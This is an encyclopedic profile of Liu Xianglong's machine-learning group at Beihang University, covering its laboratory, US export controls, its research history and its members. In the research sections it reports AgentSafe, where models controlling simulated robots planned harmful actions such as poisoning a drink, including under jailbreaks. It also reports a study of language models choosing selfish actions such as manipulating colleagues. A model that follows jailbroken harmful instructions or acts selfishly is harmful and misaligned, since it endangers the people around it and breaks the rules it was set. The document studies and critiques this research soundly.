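# Liu Xianglong's research group at Beihang University: history, members and institutional setting

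## The group's founder and the state laboratory that houses it

Liu Xianglong (刘祥龙; Xianglong Liu on his papers) is a professor of computer science at Beihang University in Beijing, where he leads a research group in machine learning. The group began with fast image search, then moved on to shrinking neural networks to run on modest hardware. Since about 2019 it has also published steadily on ways to attack AI systems and defend them, which is why people who follow AI safety in China often come across his name. His list of papers to 2024 includes attacks on X-ray baggage screening, crowd counting, and models that combine vision and language, all three at leading computer-security conferences. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists him as *Xianglong Liu 0001* to distinguish him from six other researchers with the same name, two of them at institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

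Hashing turns an image or other item into a short string of bits, so that similar items get similar strings and a computer can find them quickly. Quantization stores a neural network's numbers in few bits, as few as one each, so that the network runs faster and takes less memory. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately made a small change to so that a model gets it wrong. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy when people change its inputs to make it fail. AI security is the study of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. It is narrower than AI safety, which also covers harm without an attacker, such as a system that misleads its users because of how its developers trained it.

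The efficiency work and the security work overlap. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Quantized Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the laboratory that houses Liu Xianglong's group, starts from the observation that quantization helps networks run on small devices but leaves them vulnerable to real-world noise.

### The laboratory

That laboratory is a state key laboratory, a research unit inside a Chinese university or institute that the central government approves, funds and reviews. A national laboratory is larger and is not part of any one university. Beihang is also deputy director of a national laboratory, Zhongguancun Laboratory, according to Beihang University's *School of Cyber Science and Technology*.

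In 1988 the central government's planning commission decided to build a laboratory at Beihang for software development environments, the tools and systems programmers use to make software. Formal construction began in 1992, and the laboratory passed its national acceptance review in 1995. Beihang University's *State Key Laboratory of software development environment* (2014) gives these dates and lists 25 permanent staff, including one academician, eight professors and 12 associate professors, as well as 61 doctoral students and 158 postgraduates. These figures are probably older than the page, because the latest dated event it mentions is a 2005 prize and it includes 10 terabytes of storage in its description of the laboratory's advanced equipment.

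Much of the laboratory's work came from state programmes. It had taken on nearly 160 projects since 1997, including two under the government's 973 Programme for basic research and 25 under its 863 Programme for high technology. Its researchers had published about 500 papers and earned a little over 30 million yuan from their intellectual property.

Li Wei, a computer scientist with a doctorate from Edinburgh, directed the laboratory for part of its history. He was president of Beihang from 2002 to 2009 and is a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. These details are slightly uncertain because they come from *Members of CAS & CAE*, a Beihang page that survives as a copy on an unrelated website. According to the copy, he was director at some point after his presidency ended. By November 2017 the director was Ma Dianfu, who researches service-oriented software and safety-critical embedded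 software.

By then the laboratory's research extended well beyond programming tools. Beihang University's *State Key Laboratory of Software Development Environment* (2017) lists the theory of software, the Internet of Things and the management of "massive unstructured data" among its directions. It also mentions an ambition to become a data-analysis centre for international physics, and commits the laboratory to the nation's strategic goals and major national projects. Searching millions of images involves managing unstructured data, which may explain why a computer-vision group developed in a software laboratory. Of the seven national-level laboratories listed in Beihang University's *National Level* (2019), only this one and a virtual-reality laboratory focus on computing. The others work on subjects such as aero-engines, fluid mechanics and flight control.

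### From "software development" to "critical software"

The laboratory is now the National Key Laboratory of Complex and Critical Software Environment (复杂关键软件环境全国重点实验室). The new name comes from a nationwide reform in which the government restructured its state key laboratories and renamed them national key laboratories. The reform came in waves. A mechanics laboratory at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics (NUAA) was among the first to go through it, in 2022, according to NUAA's *State Key Laboratory of Mechanics and Control for Mechanical Structures* (2025). In January 2024, three ministries approved the satellite information systems laboratory at the Institute of Software, Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to the institute's *天基综合信息系统全国重点实验室*.

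The date of the Beihang laboratory's name change has to be inferred from indirect evidence. Xiao and colleagues still used the old name, the State Key Laboratory of Software Development Environment, in April 2023. Beihang University's *School of Software*, a page with a 2025 copyright line, has the new name but no date for the change. The new name most likely came into use between the two, but official approval could have come before April 2023, since academics often keep an old affiliation long after it has lapsed. For example, Liu Xianglong's homepage still has the old name in a copy that NetAtlas (2024), an index of websites, updated in March 2026.

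The School of Software, which uses the laboratory as a research platform, lists basic software, large-scale industrial software, safety-critical software and intelligent software engineering under "critical" software. Its staff help to check the security of operating systems developed in China and test software for major state projects. The school also says that it now trains people primarily for national strategy, where market demand used to come first. This is one school's account, not a charter for the laboratory, but it suggests a shift of emphasis. The laboratory's name used to describe tools for programmers and now describes software on which the state depends, which clearly leaves room for research into whether AI models fail under attack.

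The laboratory's new name does not by itself indicate a defence mission. In Nanjing, NUAA's *关于印发《国家级重点实验室建设运行的指导意见》的通知* (2023) directs that university's own national-level laboratories to serve the major strategic needs of the state and of national defence, and to organise their research around yearly tasks. But it covers laboratories that the science ministry, the defence-industry regulator or the military's science and technology commission established, so the category includes both civilian and military foundations. Beihang's software laboratory began under a civilian planning body, and none of the Beihang pages above links it to a military one.

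### Liu Xianglong's training and posts

Liu Xianglong earned his bachelor's degree and doctorate at Beihang under Li Wei, a former director of the laboratory. During the doctorate he went to Columbia University in New York as a joint student of Shih-Fu Chang, whose Digital Video and Multimedia Lab worked on searching images and video. He and Chang continued to work together, publishing a paper on hashing with Junfeng He in 2017.

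The 2026 copy of his homepage at NetAtlas lists several awards for younger researchers. The National Natural Science Foundation of China gave him a grant from its Excellent Young Scientists Fund. He entered a young-talent scheme of the China Computer Federation in 2015 and the Beijing Nova Program, the city's scheme for young scientists, in 2019. Microsoft Research Asia, the company's laboratory in Beijing, chose him for its StarTrack Program. By 2026 he was a full professor in the School of Computer Science and Engineering.

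Liu Xianglong's university profile, which has no clear date, lists two further management posts: deputy director of the national key laboratory, under its new name, and vice dean. He therefore helps run the laboratory where his group works, and he held that post after the reform. The profile doesn't say which school he is vice dean of, though Computer Science and Engineering, where he holds his chair, is the natural guess. It describes his research as visual big data, including large-scale retrieval, learning from few examples and the detection of small objects. It doesn't mention attacks or security, which is a little surprising given his reputation abroad.

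### Beihang's defence ties and US export controls

Beihang started as an aeronautical institute and has kept close links with China's defence industry. It is one of seven universities that people who study the sector call the "Seven Sons of National Defence", according to *Chinese Aerospace Institute Added to U.S. Export Control List*, a brief by the risk-data firm Kharon. *The 2025 expansion*, by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, ranks Beihang in the global top ten for research in several critical technologies, including drones.

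Beihang University has been on the US Department of Commerce's Entity List since 14 May 2001, when the department added it and 11 other Chinese organisations. Under US export controls, exporters need a licence to send specified items to anyone on the list. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List*, the department first published the list in 1997 to keep goods away from weapons of mass destruction programmes, and later widened the grounds for listing to include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy.

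The Bureau of Export Administration's *Entity List* (2001) sorted its 12 new entries into three levels. Beihang, listed under its older name, Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, was placed in the strictest, where exporters need a licence for every item subject to US export rules. Northwestern Polytechnical University, added the same day, was placed in a milder level that exempted the least sensitive goods. Officials were to review each Beihang application separately and refuse it if the export would make a material contribution to missile proliferation.

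On 2 March 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023) replaced the case-by-case review with a presumption of denial, citing the university's contributions to China's military modernisation. The rule also added ten aliases to the entry. Kharon describes these as ten research institutes affiliated with Beihang, including one that the university and the city of Ningbo had founded in 2018. The restrictions on Beihang had not previously covered the Ningbo institute because it was a separate legal entity. Base's *Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics (BUAA)* (2026), a third-party copy of US screening data, shows the listing still in force on 28 April 2026.

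The listing covers goods, software and technology. An American firm needs a licence to sell Beihang even an ordinary product that it could send to another Chinese buyer without one, and its application will probably be refused. Liu Xianglong's office is at 37 Xueyuan Road, the first address in the entry, so equipment for his group falls under the same rule as equipment for an aero-engine laboratory. But the stated reason for the listing concerns the university as a whole. The entry lists only the university and its regional institutes, and neither the 2001 rule nor the 2023 rule describes any military use of the group's research.

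Liu Xianglong's group can still publish. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted papers from Liu and his co-authors in 2022 and 2023. Its *Institutional Eligibility* policy excludes only Specially Designated Nationals, the people and organisations on a separate and much harsher US sanctions list, and anyone who represents or is affiliated with them. Base also checked Beihang against that list and found no match.

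For four days in March 2026 this looked less secure. The conference's new handbook refused peer review and publication to organisations under US sanctions, and linked to a database that included the Entity List, according to the Wired story *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*. Taken literally, the rule excluded every author at Beihang. The China Association for Science and Technology said it would stop accepting applications for funding to attend, as Baptista reported for Reuters, and some Chinese scientists declined invitations to help oversee peer review. The organisers then withdrew the rule. NeurIPS (2026) apologised and attributed the error to a miscommunication with its lawyers, but The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) found that ill feeling remained in April.

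A Pentagon list has also made joint work with Americans harder. Section 1286 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 requires the Pentagon to list foreign institutions that it considers a risk to US government-funded research. The Department of War says the purpose is to counter unwanted foreign influence, in its *Introduction to Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, and the copy of the list at the University of Pittsburgh includes Beihang. In July 2026 the list reached 130 institutions, 88 of them in mainland China. According to Frontado (2026), in *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities*, restrictions that take effect in the 2026 financial year bar researchers with Pentagon funding from collaborating with any listed institution or using its equipment.

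Three months later the Pentagon ordered 30 US universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing their federal funding, as Peck (2026) reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*. A Beihang doctoral student who wanted a stay like Liu Xianglong's at Columbia would now probably need a host with no Pentagon grants.

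## From image search to adversarial robustness and large-model safety

Liu Xianglong's first listed papers, from 2010, are about detecting speech in noisy recordings and packing cubes to a schedule. By 2012 he had moved to image search, and dblp lists at least two of his conference papers on hashing for each year from then through 2018.

### Searching with short codes

To search a large image collection, a computer first turns each image into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar vectors. A million vectors of 512 four-byte numbers take up about 2 GB, but the same images stored as 64-bit codes take up only 8 MB. Comparing two codes is also fast, because the computer only has to count the bits that differ.

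A short code loses detail, so the choice of which bits to keep matters. *Hash Bit Selection*, which Liu Xianglong wrote with Junfeng He, Bo Lang and his Columbia host Shih-Fu Chang, addresses that choice. It appeared in 2013 at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference.

Even with short codes, checking a query against every item takes a million comparisons. A hash table avoids this by grouping items into buckets by code, so the computer only searches the query's bucket. But the search misses a similar image if its code differs by a single bit, because that image is in another bucket. The usual solution is to build several tables, each using different bits.

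Suppose each table uses k bits, and a truly similar image matches the query on any one bit with probability p. If the bits are independent, the image shares the query's bucket with probability pᵏ. With L independent tables, the chance that at least one of them finds it, called the recall, is

1 − (1 − pᵏ)ᴸ

For p = 0.9 and k = 16, one table finds 19% of the similar images, ten tables find 87%, and reaching 99% takes 23 tables.

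Most of that extra work is repetition. The tenth table would find 19% by itself, but it adds only three percentage points to the 84% found by the first nine. If no two tables found the same image, five would find 93%. That is an ideal limit, but it shows how much there is to gain from tables that find what the others miss. Each extra table also brings in more unrelated images.

*Structure Sensitive Quantization*, a page on the group's website, argues that independent tables are redundant, so a search needs a huge number of them and loses precision. It therefore favors what it calls complementary tables. The group's papers on the problem run from *Reciprocal Hash Tables* in 2013 to *Complementary Binary Quantization* in 2018.

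### Smaller and faster networks

In 2017 Liu Xianglong co-authored a paper on centred weight normalization, with Huang Lei as first author. The method shifts a layer's weights to average zero and rescales them to a fixed length throughout training, which helps the network learn faster.

The group's website lists this paper under "Hash-based Approximate Computing". The group argues there that bit operations on binary codes could replace much of the arithmetic in machine learning, including deep learning. So the group itself presented its early work on networks as an extension of hashing.

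Binary networks take the idea further by storing each weight as +1 or −1. A network with 25 million weights needs 100 MB at four bytes per weight, but about 3 MB at one bit per weight. In 2019 the group published *Differentiable Soft Quantization*, a paper on networks with few bits per weight, and in 2020 it published a method for binary networks. It then applied binary weights to the language model BERT (2022) and to large language models (2024).

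A shared technical problem probably also helped people who knew hashing move into this field. Both hashing and binary networks turn numbers into bits with the sign function, which gives +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. Networks learn by following the gradient, which measures how much the error changes when a number changes slightly. But the sign function is flat everywhere except for a jump at zero, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. Anyone who trains a hashing model or a binary network this way needs a workaround, such as replacing the jump with a smooth curve. This link is an inference, since the group's website connects binary codes with faster deep learning but doesn't mention gradients.

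### The turn to robustness

Someone attacking an image classifier f has an image x with the correct label y, and looks for a change d that does the most damage:

maximise loss(f(x + d), y), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is, and ε limits the size of the change. An adversarial patch is a printed or digital pattern, confined to one area of a scene, that causes a vision model to make mistakes. The main limit on a patch is the area it covers.

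The group turned to this problem in 2019, when *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches* appeared at AAAI, a general AI conference. Its first author was Liu Aishan (Aishan Liu on papers). Dblp lists no earlier paper by Liu Xianglong on attacking or defending a model. The "noise-robust" speech detector of 2010 dealt with background noise rather than attacks.

The group's programme included defence almost from the start. Liu Xianglong was an author of six preprints (papers released before peer review) in September 2019, three of them about making networks more robust. The next year the group tested attacks on automatic checkouts, using adversarial patches, and on embodied agents, which are AI systems that act in a physical or simulated space.

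### A patch that helps

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World*, did the opposite of an attacker and looked for a pattern that makes a model's answer as correct as possible. The pattern forms a frame around an object such as a road sign, so that a model can still recognise the sign in snow or under attack. The frame takes up a fifth of the image and doesn't cover the object, and the model needs no retraining.

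The authors make a separate frame for each class of object, in two stages. They start with a blank frame and no photograph, and adjust the frame until a standard network confidently assigns it to the right class. Formally, they minimise −log P(k | δ), where δ is the frame and k is the class. The network therefore classifies the "no entry" frame as "no entry" before any sign is placed inside it.

In the second stage, they place the frame around clean photographs of that class. For each of four networks, they adjust a separate copy of the frame to raise the probability of the correct answer. They then combine the copies by matching their Gram matrices, which record the visual features that tend to occur together in an image. They reason that different networks rely on similar overall impressions of an object, so a frame built from what the four have in common should also help other networks.

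They first tested the frames on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, to which they added 16 kinds of corruption, such as fog and rain, as well as adversarial patches and adversarial light. The frames raised the accuracy of one network, VGG-16, from 55% to 91% on corrupted images and from 20% to 41% on images with adversarial patches. Averaged over all four networks, the gain was about 32 percentage points for corruption, 20 for patches and 15 for light. Both stages improved accuracy. On corrupted images, the ResNet-50 network reached 62% with only the basic second-stage objective, 71% with the first stage added, and 76% with the full method.

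But these tests used the same four networks that had shaped the frames. When Wang and colleagues made a frame with one network and tried it on the other three, it lowered accuracy on clean images every time. A frame made with VGG-16 cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 95% to 84% on clean images, and from 54% to 27% under adversarial patches. In most of these transfer tests, using no frame would have been better, although the frames usually beat the rival method and Wang and colleagues say they transfer well between networks. They also report that frames made with more networks work better on networks that weren't used to make them.

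For the physical test, they printed frames for three road signs on campus. They photographed each sign in ordinary conditions, in simulated snow, with changed brightness, and with an adversarial patch stuck on it, taking nine photographs for each combination of sign, condition and method. ResNet models recognised the sign in 51 of 108 photographs without a frame, 46 of 108 with the rival method and 75 of 108 with the defensive frame. The gain is large, but individual results rest on very few photographs. For the speed-limit sign in snow, the improvement was from four correct out of nine to five. The camera was also never more than a metre from the sign, much closer than a car would be when it has to read one.

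The frames probably work in part as labels. They raised VGG-16's accuracy from 93% to 99% even on clean images, which suggests that the network was using the frame as well as the object to classify them. This is fine for road signs, because whoever puts up a sign knows what it is, but nobody can attach the right frame to a pedestrian or a suitcase in advance.

### Robots that accept dangerous instructions

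By 2025 the group was also testing models that follow instructions. In *AGENTSAFE*, Liu Aishan, Ying Zonghao and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models as controllers for a simulated household robot. Most of the authors, including both lead authors, were at Beihang, and Liu Xianglong listed affiliations with both Beihang and Zhongguancun Laboratory.

The benchmark has 45 simulated rooms, with 30 dangerous and 10 harmless instructions for each. The dangerous ones are based on Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and cover harm to people ("poison the person's drink"), to surroundings ("set fire to the curtains") and to the robot itself. These categories match the laws only loosely, since the Second Law is about obeying orders, not property. The researchers then rewrote each of the 1,350 dangerous instructions with six known jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to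 produce output it was trained to refuse. This added 8,100 instructions, for a total of 9,900.

The researchers scored each stage separately: whether the model identified the objects in the room, whether it refused or made a workable plan, and whether the simulated robot carried out the plan. GPT-4 judged the refusals and plans. The table shows how often each model refused, as a percentage.

| Model | Harm to people, plain request | Harm to people, jailbreak | Harm to surroundings, plain request | Harm to surroundings, jailbreak |
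|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4V-9B | 90 | 58 | 28 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 85 | 12 | 48 |
| Grok-2 Vision | 60 | 65 | 4 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46 | 62 | 4 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32 | 55 | 2 | 15 |

The clearest result is that the models rarely refused plain requests to damage a home. Gemini refused 2% of them and made a workable plan for 75%. The robot carried out far fewer of these plans, at most 22% for any model. This may not reflect caution, since the simulator doesn't support every action and GLM's robot completed only 5% of its harmless tasks.

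Liu Aishan and colleagues also conclude that jailbreaks greatly reduced refusals, but their averages show this only for GLM. For the other four models, refusals rose or stayed level, and workable plans became less common, perhaps because the rewritten instructions were harder to understand. Results from the last stage give their concern some support, since completed actions that harm people rose from 0.2% to between 2% and 3% for Qwen and Gemini. All the models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

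Other researchers had already found a similar weakness. Models tested on SafeAgentBench, a 2024 benchmark with 450 hazardous household tasks, rejected only 5% to 10% of hazardous instructions, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). The review's main criticism of such benchmarks, including AgentSafe, is that they are mostly limited to household simulators.

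### Selfish choices without an attacker

A second paper from 2025, *Uncovering Strategic Egoism Behaviors in Large Language Models* by Zhang Yaoyuan, Liu Aishan and colleagues, examined whether language models put their own interests first when a task rewards it, even without an attacker. All but one of the authors were at Beihang, and a 2026 version appeared in the Findings of ACL, a language-technology conference.

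They wrote 160 workplace scenarios, 32 each for education, markets, government, business and healthcare. Each scenario gives the model a role, rules to follow and an incentive to bend them, such as a performance review. The model then picks one of seven actions, six of which are selfish, such as manipulating colleagues, getting round a rule or taking an unfair share of resources.

Across seven models, 69% of choices were selfish, from 51% for Llama 3.1 to 88% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Since six of the seven options are selfish, a model choosing at random would choose selfishly 86% of the time. Six of the seven models chose selfishly less often than that, and on average the models picked the one unselfish option about twice as often as chance would predict. The results are better evidence of differences between models than of the pervasive selfishness that Zhang and colleagues infer from them.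 A version with equal numbers of selfish and unselfish options would be a much better test.

The authors also found that models that scored higher on selfishness tended to produce more toxic text. This is weak evidence of a common cause, because the comparison covered only seven models and Gemini scored highest on both measures.

### Counting the papers

The table below covers Liu Xianglong's conference papers, sorted by title, with each paper counted at most once. It leaves out journal articles and preprints because many of them are versions of the same work. Dblp separates him from his namesakes, but its list stops in mid-November 2025. A second list, ML Anthology's *Liu, Xianglong*, adds six relevant papers from two large 2025 conferences. It also includes a 2024 paper, *IntraMix*, which the count leaves out because dblp doesn't attribute it to him.

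| Year | Hashing | Efficient networks | Robustness, security, safety and fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017–2018 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| 2019 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2021 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2022 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 2023 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| 2024 | 0 | 15 | 6 |
| 2025 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 29 | 42 | 31 |

Some of the sorting is debatable. Weight normalization counts as efficiency here, and a few papers on which Liu is a middle author may include little work by his group. But moving a handful of papers wouldn't change the pattern. The group's work on hashing for image search declined after 2018 and was gone by 2022. Its work on efficiency and robustness grew together, and in 2024 efficiency was well ahead.

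The same people work on adversarial robustness and model compression. Liu Aishan's list of selected publications mostly covers attacks, defences and fairness, but it also includes the binary version of BERT and two benchmarks for compressing models.

The balance may now be shifting. Of the 31 preprints dblp lists for 2025, 19 are about robustness, security, safety or fairness and seven are about efficiency. Many preprints become conference papers about a year later, so the 2026 figures could be quite different.

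### Is this safety research?

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, which makes the question harder to ask in Chinese. In 2025, Liu Aishan, Liu Xianglong and four co-authors published a textbook, 人工智能安全导论, whose title could mean an introduction to either. Its English title on Liu Aishan's list is *Introduction to AI Security*, but the code for the defensive frames is in an online account with "safety" in its name, "nlsde-safety-team". The "nlsde" comes from the laboratory's old name.

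Outside reviewers classify at least some of the group's work as safety research. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of models that control robots, separates tests of whether a robot resists deliberate interference from tests of whether it recognises a dangerous task in normal operation. It places the group's AgentSafe in the second category.

One could object that research on attacks isn't alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. A vision model that misreads a road sign because of a sticker has no bad intentions, and a language model that resists every known jailbreak could still deceive its users. Most of the 31 papers in the last column are open to this objection.

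The reply is that safety training is little use if it fails as soon as someone tries to get round it, so alignment needs people who test it under pressure. This argument supports the jailbreak studies well, but the work on road-sign stickers only weakly. The work on selfish choices is a better answer because it involves no attacker and it calls for a "behaviorally grounded alignment perspective".

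In 2025, the group also published two methods for changing how language models behave, one to reduce stereotypes and the other to reduce toxic language. These are fairly modest alignment problems. No title on dblp's list concerns supervising models more capable than people, or detecting models that behave well only when watched.

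## Members, training and careers

Liu Xianglong co-supervises most of his known research students, at first usually with Li Wei, who had supervised his own doctorate. Together they supervised Liu Aishan, Wang Jiakai and Qin Haotong, who finished their doctorates in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Students who started in 2021 or later don't name Li Wei as a supervisor. Their second supervisor is more often a younger colleague, such as Guo Jinyang for compression or Wang Jiakai for attacks in the physical world.

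Liu Xianglong's rank may partly explain the early arrangement. He was still an associate professor around 2020, and Chinese universities have often allowed only full professors to supervise doctoral students.

The documentation for AISafety, a project to test AI models, calls the group DIG and lists Liu Xianglong, two doctoral students, three master's students and two undergraduates as its eight "main members". The list probably dates from the 2020–21 academic year, because it describes Wang Jiakai as a third-year doctoral student and Wang's older homepage gives a start date of September 2018. Both undergraduates soon had papers at leading conferences. Liu Shunchang was first author on the 2022 paper about attacking crowd counters, and Yin Zixin was second author on the paper about defensive frames.

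### Liu Aishan

Liu Aishan (刘艾杉) leads much of the group's security work and earned all three degrees at Beihang. According to Liu Aishan's homepage, Li Wei supervised the bachelor's (2013) and master's (2016) degrees, and Li Wei and Liu Xianglong co-supervised the doctorate (2021).

During the doctorate, Liu Aishan interned under Liwei Wang at the AI laboratory of Tencent, the Chinese internet company, in 2019. Liu Aishan then visited Dacheng Tao at the University of Sydney in 2020 and Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2021. Both visits took place during the pandemic, so some of the work may have been remote.

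The Sydney visit built on an existing collaboration with Dacheng Tao, who in 2019 co-authored the group's first paper on adversarial patches and later worked on the defensive frames with Wang and colleagues.

By January 2025, Liu Aishan was an associate professor at Beihang, based in the state key laboratory. *Aishan Liu*, a profile on the academic conference website Researchr, also lists an affiliation with the Institute of Dataspace.

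The homepage lists 11 accepted papers in 2022, 16 in 2023 and 14 in 2024, in computer vision, machine learning, computer security and software engineering. The average of more than one paper a month suggests a team, and Liu Aishan recruits doctoral, master's and visiting students. One of the 2024 papers, GenderCARE, won an award at CCS, a leading security conference, for its released code and data.

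Liu Aishan, who received a doctorate in 2021, lists service as an area chair that year at IJCAI, a general AI conference, and in 2024 at NeurIPS. An invitation to serve at ICML followed for 2025. NeurIPS and ICML are two of the main machine-learning conferences. Area chairs oversee the reviews for a batch of papers and recommend which ones to accept. The largest conferences need hundreds of area chairs, so the role shows acceptance in the field more than eminence.

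A more distinctive contribution is a series of workshops on adversarial machine learning at CVPR. Liu Aishan co-organised the first four in the table. Hu Jin, one of Liu Xianglong's doctoral students, helped organise the fifth, but it isn't clear whether Liu Aishan was still involved.

| Year | Theme of the CVPR workshop |
|---|---|
| 2022 | The Art of Robustness: Devil and Angel in Adversarial Machine Learning |
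| 2023 | Art of Robustness |
| 2024 | Robustness of Foundation Models |
| 2025 | Foundation Models + X |
| 2026 | Safety of Vision-Language Agents |

Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. The series' themes moved from image classifiers to large models and then to agents, as did the group's own papers. The word "safety" first appears in 2026, although the organisers still call the series adversarial machine learning.

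Liu Aishan also co-organised three workshops on practical deep learning, at AAAI in 2022 and 2023 and at an IEEE conference in 2024. The 2024 workshop was about making language models efficient and reliable, which covers both halves of the group's research. Qin Haotong, who works on compression, had organising roles at the same conferences in the same years.

The group's 2025 textbook on AI security presents this work to students. Details of the book come from Liu Aishan's own publication list rather than a publisher, and there is no evidence yet of how many courses use it.

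### Other faculty

Li Tianlin is an associate professor in the School of Computer Science and Engineering and a member of Liu Xianglong's team. Li moved to Beihang, probably in late 2025 or early 2026, after a research fellowship under Liu Yang at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

Much of Li Tianlin's research applies the methods of software testing to neural networks. For example, a researcher can test a model for fairness by searching for pairs of people who differ only in sex or race but get different decisions. Li Tianlin has also published on detecting jailbreaks and on backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a chosen trigger is present.

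The appointment formalised an old collaboration. Xie Xiaofei (2024), a computer scientist in Singapore, lists a 2021 paper on adversarial robustness with Li Tianlin as first author and Liu Aishan and Liu Xianglong as co-authors. Li also co-authored the group's 2025 study of selfish choices by language models.

Guo Jinyang studied in Australia, earning a first degree from the University of New South Wales and a doctorate from the University of Sydney. Beihang University's *Jinyang Guo* dates the doctorate to 2018–2022. Guo Jinyang is now an assistant professor in the state key laboratory and Beihang's Institute of Artificial Intelligence, and works on models that need less computing power, less data or fewer labels.

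Guo Jinyang calls Liu Xianglong a collaborator and recruits students to a separate group, so calling Guo a member of Liu's group may be too strong. But Liu co-supervises six of the 12 students (seven doctoral and five master's) on Guo's student list, which runs into 2026.

Liu Xianglong and Guo Jinyang may be sharing fewer students. Four of the six students who started in 2024 have both supervisors, but only one of the five who started in 2025 does. The other shared student, Ding Yifu, started a doctorate in 2021, before Guo had finished at Sydney, and so probably began with Liu. The numbers are tiny, but they are what one would expect if Guo, a young academic, were becoming independent.

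Ma Yuqing has worked with Liu Xianglong for longer than either of them and co-authored the 2019 patch paper. Ma started in hashing and moved to few-shot learning, in which a model learns a new category from a few examples. Ma's more recent work includes knowledge editing, which changes a particular fact in a trained language model without retraining the whole model.

Ma Yuqing and Liu Xianglong co-authored at least five papers from 2025, covering few-shot learning, jailbreaks, language-model alignment, answering questions from retrieved documents, and weather prediction. Ma Yuqing's formal post is unclear, so these papers are the evidence for current membership in the group.

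### Doctoral students

Li Simin studied electronic engineering at Beihang, began a master's degree there under Lü Weifeng in 2020, and moved to a doctorate under Liu Xianglong in September 2021. Li works on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI agents learn by trial and error to act as a team, and studies how the team can still do its job when one agent breaks down or an attacker takes it over. The defenders don't know which agent will fail, and the number of possible failure combinations grows exponentially with the size of the team.

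Li Simin's CV dates from about the start of 2024, so the doctorate may now be finished. Liu Zhiqian took up the same topic in the laboratory as an undergraduate and planned to start a doctorate under Liu Xianglong in September 2026, while moving towards models that control robots.

Hu Jin, the workshop organiser, started a doctorate in 2023 and expects to finish around the end of 2027. Hu's supervisors are Liu Xianglong, Xu Ke and Wang Jiakai, and Hu is affiliated with both Beihang and Zhongguancun Laboratory. The work there uses physical adversarial examples to test vision models for applications such as self-driving cars. At least one other doctoral student has a similar arrangement, with Liu Xianglong and Wang Jiakai among the supervisors.

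The group seems to recruit its students mostly from Beihang's undergraduates. Liu Aishan, Wang Jiakai, Qin Haotong, Li Simin and Liu Zhiqian all took their first degrees there. Outside training has come mainly through study visits and faculty such as Guo Jinyang and Li Tianlin.

### Former members

Wang Jiakai finished a bachelor's degree at Beihang in 2018 and a doctorate in 2022, and is now an associate researcher at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a rank roughly equal to associate professor. Wang specialises in attacks and defences that work on real objects, such as the frames for road signs. In 2021 Wang was one of seven students from mainland China selected for IJCAI's doctoral consortium, where students present their thesis work.

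Wang Jiakai has changed employer but still works closely with the group. Wang has supervised students with Liu Xianglong and was the corresponding author on a 2025 jailbreak study with Liu and Ma Yuqing.

Qin Haotong finished a bachelor's degree at Beihang in 2019 and a doctorate in 2024, and is now a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zürich, after an earlier visit there as a student. Qin works mainly on compression, especially networks with one-bit weights. As a student, Qin interned at ByteDance, Tencent and Microsoft Research Asia, and won a Baidu Scholarship in 2023. Qin has continued to work with the group outside compression, as a co-author of Hu Jin's 2026 paper on generating physical attacks in real time.

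Huang Lei belongs to an earlier generation and is less closely tied to the group. He names only Li Wei as supervisor of his bachelor's degree (2010) and doctorate (2018), though he spent 2015–2016 with Jia Deng at the University of Michigan. He works on normalization and wrote two papers on it with Liu Xianglong in 2017, the paper on centred weights and one that Huang Lei's publication list calls *Projection Based Weight Normalization*.

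Huang Lei then worked at the Inception Institute of Artificial Intelligence in the United Arab Emirates until 2020. He returned to Beihang in January 2021 and is an associate professor in its AI school, according to Beihang University's *Enrolment Information*. He has his own students and is better described as Liu Xianglong's colleague and former co-author than as a member of the group.

### Regular co-authors

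Gong Ruihao leads a team at SenseTime, a Chinese computer-vision company, that makes models faster and easier to deploy, and became an associate research director there in June 2023. Gong was first author of *Differentiable Soft Quantization*, a 2019 paper written with Liu Xianglong, and Gong's past honours include recognition from Beihang. Gong names two SenseTime researchers, not Liu, as supervisors, so the documented tie to Liu is co-authorship.

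Xiao Yisong was probably a student, but no statement of Xiao's position confirms it. Dblp lists Xiao as first author of a 2023 paper on the robustness of quantized models, with Liu Aishan, Qin Haotong, Guo Jinyang and Liu Xianglong among the co-authors. A fairness-testing paper from the same year adds Li Tianlin as a co-author. First authorship of papers that list Liu Xianglong last is typical of a student.

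### Where students go, and how many there are

Guo Jinyang lists the next step for three former master's students whom Liu Xianglong co-supervised. He Changyi, who finished in 2025, had an offer from Ant Group, the Chinese payments company. Chen Hong went to Alibaba through Ali Star, its recruitment scheme for outstanding graduates. Lü Chengtao started a doctorate at Nanyang Technological University.

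These three are unlikely to be typical. All won the National Scholarship, a competitive state award, and had papers at major conferences. Supervisors also have a reason to publicise students who do well.

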